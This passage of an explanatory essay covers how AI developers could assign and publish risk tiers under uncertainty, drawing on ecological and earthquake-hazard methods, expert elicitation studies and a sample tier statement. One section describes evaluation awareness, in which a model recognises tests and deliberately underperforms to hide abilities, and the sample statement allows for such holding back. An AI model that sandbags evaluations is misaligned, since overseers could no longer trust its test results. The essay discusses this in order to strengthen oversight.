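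Requiring proof of danger would create a bad incentive too, because a developer could stay in the lower tier by not looking for evidence. The rule-out standard at least makes the developer produce some evidence, although the developer can still gain from using tests too weak to reveal the danger. Having outside evaluators make the estimates, and fixing the tolerance before they start, would help, but not much if the higher tier required something the company could not do. Karnofsky's solution was to set ambitious but achievable safety goals, and to publish risk assessments that no longer trigger a pause automatically. That should make it easier for the company to be candid, but GovAI thinks dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It might be better to keep automatic consequences but choose ones the company can carry out, such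 as limiting a model to vetted users.

### Avoiding an all-or-nothing choice

A developer can tighten some safeguards gradually as the chance of a higher tier increases, for example by monitoring a larger share of conversations or admitting new users more slowly. Koessler and colleagues suggest intermediate responses to a high risk estimate, such as notifying the board or a regulator, or requiring deeper tests. A small change in the estimate then causes only a small change in the response, so people have less reason to argue over whether a probability is 9% or 11%. But a developer can't publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) gradually, or take them back once anyone can download them.

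A developer can also use different tiers for different safeguards, because each safeguard has its own cost ratio. Suppose extra record-keeping is so cheap that its ratio is 19 to 1, while stronger protection against theft has a ratio of 9 to 1 and restricting useful scientific answers has a ratio of 1 to 1. From the same distribution, the developer would then choose tier 4 for records, tier 3 for security and tier 2 for restrictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes partway towards this by listing different measures for each kind of threat. However, outsiders will find several tiers harder to follow than one, and safeguards can depend on each other. For example, even excellent filters are of little use if a thief can steal the model and run it without them.

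If the developer expects to learn more, it can assign a provisional tier. Anthropic made Opus 4's protections provisional, saying it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. The announcement set no date for that decision. OpenAI settled Astra's tier within a month, but the doubt about Opus 4 persisted. A provisional tier should therefore have a review date, a list of the evidence that would change it and a rule for what happens if the evidence is still unclear. Keeping the higher tier by default is safer and gives the developer a reason to finish the tests. If the higher tier expired, a developer could escape it by waiting.

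### When is another test worth the delay?

More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change what the developer does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much the information would reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally.

Suppose each tier of over-classification costs $10 million and each tier of under-classification costs $90 million. The best choice for now is tier 3. Its expected cost is $14.7 million, of which $7.5 million comes from possible over-classification and $7.2 million from possible under-classification. A perfect test would save all of this, so no test can be worth more than $14.7 million.

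A real test would save less. Imagine one that 90% of models in tier 3 or above would pass, as would 20% of models in lower tiers:

| Result | Chance of result | Updated distribution (tiers 1, 2, 3, 4) | Best tier | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 48% | 6%, 19%, 60%, 15% | 4 | $11.6 million |
| Model fails | 52% | 23%, 69%, 6%, 2% | 2 | $10.6 million |

The average expected cost after the test is $11.1 million, so the test is worth $3.6 million. If it costs $500,000 to run and each week of delay costs $1 million, the developer should run a three-week test but not a four-week one. The developer might avoid most of the cost of delay by releasing the model under tier 3 safeguards in the meantime, if it could still tighten them afterwards, but it would have to count any harm the model might do before the result arrived if it belonged in tier 4.

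A weaker test could be worth nothing. If 60% of models in tier 3 or above would pass it, and 45% of the rest would too, tier 3 would remain the best choice whatever the result. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026), which proposes a way for businesses to choose AI trials, applies the same reasoning. It treats the value of perfect information only as an upper limit, and recommends a trial if the information it could provide is worth more than the trial costs, or if there is a separate stated reason to run it.

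A useful result can also arrive when nobody can act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a company whose evaluation programme produced findings every fortnight, while the company changed its live system only three times in five months. The company may have found problems faster than it could fix them, though it may simply have bundled many repairs into each release. A developer whose repairs lag behind its findings might do better to invest in faster ways to tighten safeguards than in another test.

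Money for testing is also more useful when spent where the doubt is greatest. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending each set of tests once its result is precise enough and moving the effort to capabilities near a boundary or to rare events. In some tests of AI agents, a single task costs hundreds of dollars, and slow testing leaves less time to fix the problems it finds. In the example, the most useful tests would separate tier 3 from tier 2 or tier 4, since confirming that the model was above tier 1 would change very little.

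### Setting thresholds on risk itself

A developer could also define tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm instead of by capability. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues gave the example of a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Such a threshold can use the same units for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company would be less likely to guard more heavily against a small risk than a large one. It also leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

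Doubt about a model's capability can be included in the risk estimate. For example, a rule might say that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. If evaluators think there is a 40% chance that the model can provide real help, and that such help would raise the yearly chance by 2 in 10,000, the expected increase is 0.8 in 10,000, which is acceptable. If other experts think the help would add 5 in 10,000, the expected increase is 2 in 10,000 and the model fails. The evaluators no longer have to decide which capability tier to assume, but they have to agree on a number that may be even harder to estimate.

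This difficulty is the main reason Koessler and colleagues recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. There were few past incidents to learn from, and companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce low estimates. They preferred to choose an acceptable level of risk, model how capabilities could lead to harm, and work out which capabilities would take the risk over that level. Those capabilities would become the thresholds developers test for. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, a company could ask different assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controlled the overall estimate.

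There is no obvious number to copy from other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. It also matters whether a threshold covers each harm separately or all harms together. American rocket regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI regulator allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten separate harms, it would accept a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

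Two years later, developers still usually use capability as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out safety margins and rarely explain how they combine several risks into one decision. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release. Many developers also measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, every addition can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

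*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework relied on undefined terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk. It recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. Jackson and colleagues say Meta comes a little closer to this than most, because it bases its cyber thresholds on outcomes such as large-scale fraud. They want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. Anthropic's current policy requires it to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no numerical limit, so readers can learn that Anthropic considers a risk justified but not how large a risk it would have refused.

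## Which of these practices would work for AI models?

AI evaluators could copy most of the ways ecologists and earthquake analysts record doubt, but some depend on conditions that AI testing doesn't meet. Unlike rare birds and earthquake faults, AI models can behave differently because someone is evaluating them, and new versions can come out every few months.

| | Invasive species (EICAT) | Red List | Earthquake hazard | Frontier AI models |
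|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people classify | The worst harm a species has done to native wildlife | A species' risk of extinction | The yearly chance of strong shaking, later reduced to a design category | A model's dangerous capabilities, or the risk it poses |
| Who judges | Assessors, then at least one reviewer | Assessors following IUCN's guidelines | Evaluators, with peer reviewers from the start | Mostly the developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers |
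| Form of the result | One level with a confidence label | One category, with the range of possible categories in the supporting documents | A weighted set of curves, with a mean and percentiles | Usually one tier, or a statement that the developer can't rule a tier out |
| What happens to dissent | The majority decides | Differing estimates widen the range | Each defensible model keeps a branch and a weight | The public rarely sees it unless an outside reviewer publishes |
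| Time | No set time; a new assessment at least every five years | No set time; a move to a lower category normally takes five years | Often two to four years for a full study | Days to months |
| Do outcomes test the judgement? | Partly, because new studies can correct the record of past harm | Occasionally, using past extinctions | Weakly, by combining many sites | A demonstration can confirm a danger, but hardly anything can prove its absence |

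The Red List and earthquake methods include minority views in the result, where they can widen a range or raise a mean. EICAT and most AI companies settle on one label, so a reader who sees only the label can't tell whether anyone disagreed. Confidence labels would be the easiest practice to borrow, but probably the least useful. When pairs of assessors scored the same insects, high confidence didn't mean they agreed.

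### A model may recognise a test

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts. One of their worries was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A model that can do this might not show everything it can do during a test.

Red List assessors can treat a lack of sightings as evidence that a bird is rare, because birdwatchers would probably have seen it if it were common. A failed test is similar evidence that an AI model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would have passed. A model may fail because it is hiding the ability, and pooling more evaluators' opinions doesn't solve this problem, because the model may have hidden it from all of them.

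The logic tree still works, because evaluators can add a branch for the possibility that the model is hiding its abilities. In the earlier example, failing a test lowered the chance that the model had reached a threshold from 20% to about 2%. If there is a 10% chance that a model above the threshold would fail on purpose, the same result lowers the chance only to 7%, and a developer with a 5% tolerance can't rule the tier out.

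Running the same kind of test again wouldn't help much, since a model that hid its ability once would probably do so again. It would be more useful to look for signs of deliberate failure, or to make the tests harder for the model to recognise as tests. The workshop's participants welcomed a move towards open-ended tests that resemble real situations, such as the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. These should be harder to tell apart from real use, though a model may still recognise them.

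### Measured ability is a lower bound

AI evaluators can't follow EICAT's rule against extrapolating from the harm a species has already done, because people will find better tools and prompts after a model's release. In one coding test, for example, experimental software more than doubled the speed-up that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

A plausible range is still a good way to report the result, but it should usually extend further above the measured ability than below it. A count of a rare species can be too high or too low, while a test of an AI model is more likely to understate an ability than overstate it. The exception is a test whose answers were in the training data. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends removing such material. It also recommends checking whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer, since someone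 may later get past the refusal.

Records of how much the scores of earlier models rose after release would help developers set the top of the range. The European Union's code of practice gives developers a reason to keep these records.

Estimates of risk can also be too low because analysts can model only some of the ways people might misuse AI. The workshop's participants therefore thought many current methods may produce lower bounds. A lower bound may be good enough for comparing two safeguards, but it is much less suitable for deciding that a model is below a threshold.

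### The developer controls the evidence

Earthquake studies also have sponsors with a stake in the results. The power industry funded one of the two big American studies in the 1980s, and that study's results carried weight because other people could examine the same faults and earthquake records. An AI developer can restrict outside evaluators' access to its model because it owns the model.

IUCN's rule that anyone can challenge a rating works badly for AI. Anthropic's most direct evidence about Claude Mythos Preview's effect on research came from work too sensitive to publish, so an outsider had little to challenge.

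Peer review from the start of a study would transfer better to AI models. Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers receive a risk report after the chief executive has approved it. If they joined before testing began, as reviewers do in earthquake studies, they could object to a weak test in time to replace it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who assess a model from those who develop it. That should make the assessment more objective, but both groups still work for a company that wants to release the model.

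Written terms of access would help more, especially if they gave reviewers the final version of the model and let the developer remove only sensitive information from the reviewers' findings. A regulator or a shared industry fund could also choose and pay the reviewers, so that they wouldn't lose their next contract for writing a critical review. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", in which some readers see more than others. Tiered disclosure would let a regulator read the details that a developer can't safely publish.

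### A study can take longer than a model stays current

Many studies of expert opinion use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and revise their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three or four months. One risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took years. By comparison, OpenAI settled Astra's cyber tier in less than a month.

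A full earthquake-style study of every model is therefore impractical, but much of the work doesn't need repeating. Estimating how much damage people could do with a certain capability takes a long time, but experts can do it before anyone builds the model. Evaluators then have to check whether a particular model has that capability, which takes less time.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this on a small scale. According to Lorenz and Fritz, cybersecurity experts considered five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they assumed it was the hardest task an AI model could solve and estimated the chance that an attacker using the model would succeed in developing malware. The starting figure without AI was 25%. A developer can then look up the estimate that matches a new model's test results.

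The estimates will go out of date as attackers and defenders change their methods. The NRC's earthquake guidelines have a sensible way to handle this, with separate options for refining, revising and replacing an old study. A developer might refine its estimates for each model, and replace them only when the old account of how attacks happen is no longer accurate.

Developers can also reserve the slow methods for the models that need them, much as earthquake researchers do with their four levels of study. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can often clear a weaker model by comparing its scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the comparison doesn't clear the model, the developer can test for particular skills that an attack would require, and then simulate large parts of the attack.

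Replacing the experts with AI would save even more time. Lorenz and Fritz gave language models the roles of different experts and had them predict how often AI agents would succeed on three sets of hacking tasks. Two leading models from 2025 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other agents' scores. However, most of the accuracy came from knowing the agents' names, and on one set the largest error was for an agent that did better than any the panel had seen. The panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. AI panels may be useful for updating old estimates, but they are least reliable when a model is well ahead of its predecessors, which is also when its risk tier matters most.

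### Checking experts without waiting for a catastrophe

Severe harm from AI is too rare for anyone to weight evaluators by how well they have predicted it. But evaluators can still predict the result of an experiment that measures one step towards such harm.

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran such an experiment in 2025 with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. To test whether AI would help, it gave one group only the internet and the other group the internet and several AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three tasks. The 77 forecasters included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

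| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. Giving their forecasts extra weight would have made the pooled forecast worse. But there were only 17 virologists, and this was one experiment, so it is weak evidence about virologists in general.

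Skill at forecasting an experiment may not carry over to forecasting a disaster. The 15 most accurate forecasters initially gave a median chance of 0.18% that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. Their record is a reason to trust them about the laboratory step, but an outbreak also depends on things the experiment didn't measure, such as how many people would try to cause one.

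Controlled experiments will become more important as attackers adopt AI. To judge how much AI adds, analysts need a baseline of attacks carried out without it, and Jackson and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to find.

### How far experts disagree about AI risk

In a 2025 survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

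These experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, while the forecasters in Active Site's experiment overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. No single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed both errors, so evaluators should probably estimate a model's ability and its practical effect separately.

The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Among Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters, the middle half of the answers about the outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

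Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the result of the experiment and seeing one another's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The range narrowed notably. The forecasters received the result and the forecasts together, so it isn't clear which caused these changes.

Discussion without decisive new evidence has done much less to resolve disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. During the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the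 worried group 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The organisers had picked people who strongly disagreed, so this was a hard test. But a larger tournament had a similar outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views, even with four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

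Both projects concerned the distant future, and what a model can do today should be easier to settle. Cybersecurity is closer to that kind of question, but experts still differed. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists for their Delphi study, and nine took part. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the gap was wider for more capable AI models. This may be partly because probabilities are capped at 100% and the number of attackers isn't capped.

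*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a large-scale tier distribution for AI. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts for a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues chose this format because asking for a single level would hide the experts' uncertainty. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions.

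After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level. Saeri and colleagues concluded that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. The experts mostly agreed about which groups were extremely vulnerable but seldom about which were moderately vulnerable. Red List assessors show the same pattern.

The scale had no level for losses between $10 billion, the upper limit of "severe", and $100 billion, the lower limit of "catastrophic". An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to pick a level arbitrarily.

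These studies suggest that discussion is worthwhile because it can expose mistakes and spread evidence. But experts may take a very long time to agree about a dangerous model, so an organisation needs a way to act while they disagree.

### A sample tier statement

Here is what a developer could publish about an invented model, using four tiers with strict safeguards from tier 3 upwards.

| Item | Model Q, cyberattacks, 1 February 2027 |
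|---|---|
| Threshold for tier 3 | The model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. "Well-defended" means that staff install security updates promptly and monitor the network day and night. |
| Plausible range | Tiers 2 to 4, which are all the tiers with at least a 5% chance |
| Tier distribution | Tier 1: 3%. Tier 2: 52%. Tier 3: 38%. Tier 4: 7%. |
| Spread of opinion | Two of the developer's staff and three outsiders gave separate estimates, with equal weight. Their chances of tier 3 or above ran from 15% to 69%. Before discussion, they ran from 10% to 80%. |
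| Hidden ability | The estimates allow a 10% chance that a model in tier 3 or above would hold back in tests. |
| Cost ratio | 9 to 1. The board set this before testing began. |
| **Chosen tier** | **Tier 3. Its safeguards apply from today.** |
| Dissent from R. Lindqvist, developer's staff | 80% for tier 2. The model succeeded only on networks with an outdated program. |
| Dissent from T. Okafor, outside evaluator | 20% for tier 4. With better tools, the model found an unknown flaw in two of ten attempts. |
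| What would change the tier | Tier 2 if the chance of tier 3 or above falls to 10% or less. Tier 4 if the chance of tier 4 rises above 10%. The most useful next test is an attack on a fully updated network, using the better tools. |
| Review date | 1 May 2027, or sooner if new tools substantially raise the model's scores. If the evidence is still unclear, tier 3 stays in force. |

Tier 3 is the right choice, even though tier 2 is the most likely, because the two kinds of classification error are weighted 9 to 1. Any ratio between about 1.2 and 13 would also lead to tier 3, so readers don't have to accept exactly 9 to 1.

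The two dissenters disagree about facts that someone can check. For example, if Model Q breaks into a fully updated network, Lindqvist's main reason no longer holds. If staff fear the consequences of dissenting, a developer could identify dissenters by job title instead of name, although it might be easy to work out who they are.

The statement would add little work to an assessment, because most of the work is in the testing. The developer would mainly need to record each evaluator's estimate before the evaluators talked to one another.

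### Would a statement like this cause delay or confusion?

A manager who wants to delay safeguards could cite a range such as "tiers 2 to 4" as evidence that the science isn't ready. The sample statement makes this hard because it applies tier 3 on the day of publication and keeps it by default. The developer could still delay the tests that might lead to tier 4, so an outside evaluator should be able to require them.

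False precision is a more serious problem. Nobody can really tell a 38% chance from a 35% chance, and Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed models can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. They report support for order-of-magnitude estimates instead. But rounding could hide differences that matter. Rounded to the nearest 10%, Model Q's chance of tier 4 would be 10%, which is exactly the threshold for a higher tier.

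A better safeguard is to test how much the numbers would have to change to alter the decision. Leaving out any one of the five evaluators still gives tier 3. However, if Okafor had put tier 4 at 40% instead of 20%, the average would have been 11%, and the developer would have had to choose tier 4. The decision is therefore secure against a move to a lower tier, but whether it moves up to tier 4 depends heavily on one person's view. Readers should know this, and a single label wouldn't show it.

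People can also misread probabilities, including the experts who produce them. On one question, a specialist in Murray and colleagues' ransomware study gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study with AI panels, some answers differed systematically from the human experts'. They traced the difference to ambiguity about what the question assumed, and clearer instructions produced consistent estimates.

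Readers can also misinterpret the percentages in a finished report. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably linked. Readers could misread a tier statement too, for example by taking "tier 3: 38%" to mean that 38% of the model's attacks succeed.

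Readers also disagree about what "very likely" means, as Wintle and colleagues note, so words are not a safe alternative. LeClerc and Joslyn found encouraging evidence that well-explained probabilities increase trust in weather forecasts. But people can check a forecast the next day and gradually learn what a 40% chance means, whereas they will hardly ever find out a model's true tier.

A developer or regulator could test the format before adopting it. It could give some readers only the label "tier 3", others the range, and others the full statement, then ask all of them how likely the model is to belong in tier 4 and what should happen next. If the readers of the full statement did worse, the developer or regulator could put the chosen tier and a one-sentence explanation at the top and leave the distribution for specialists.
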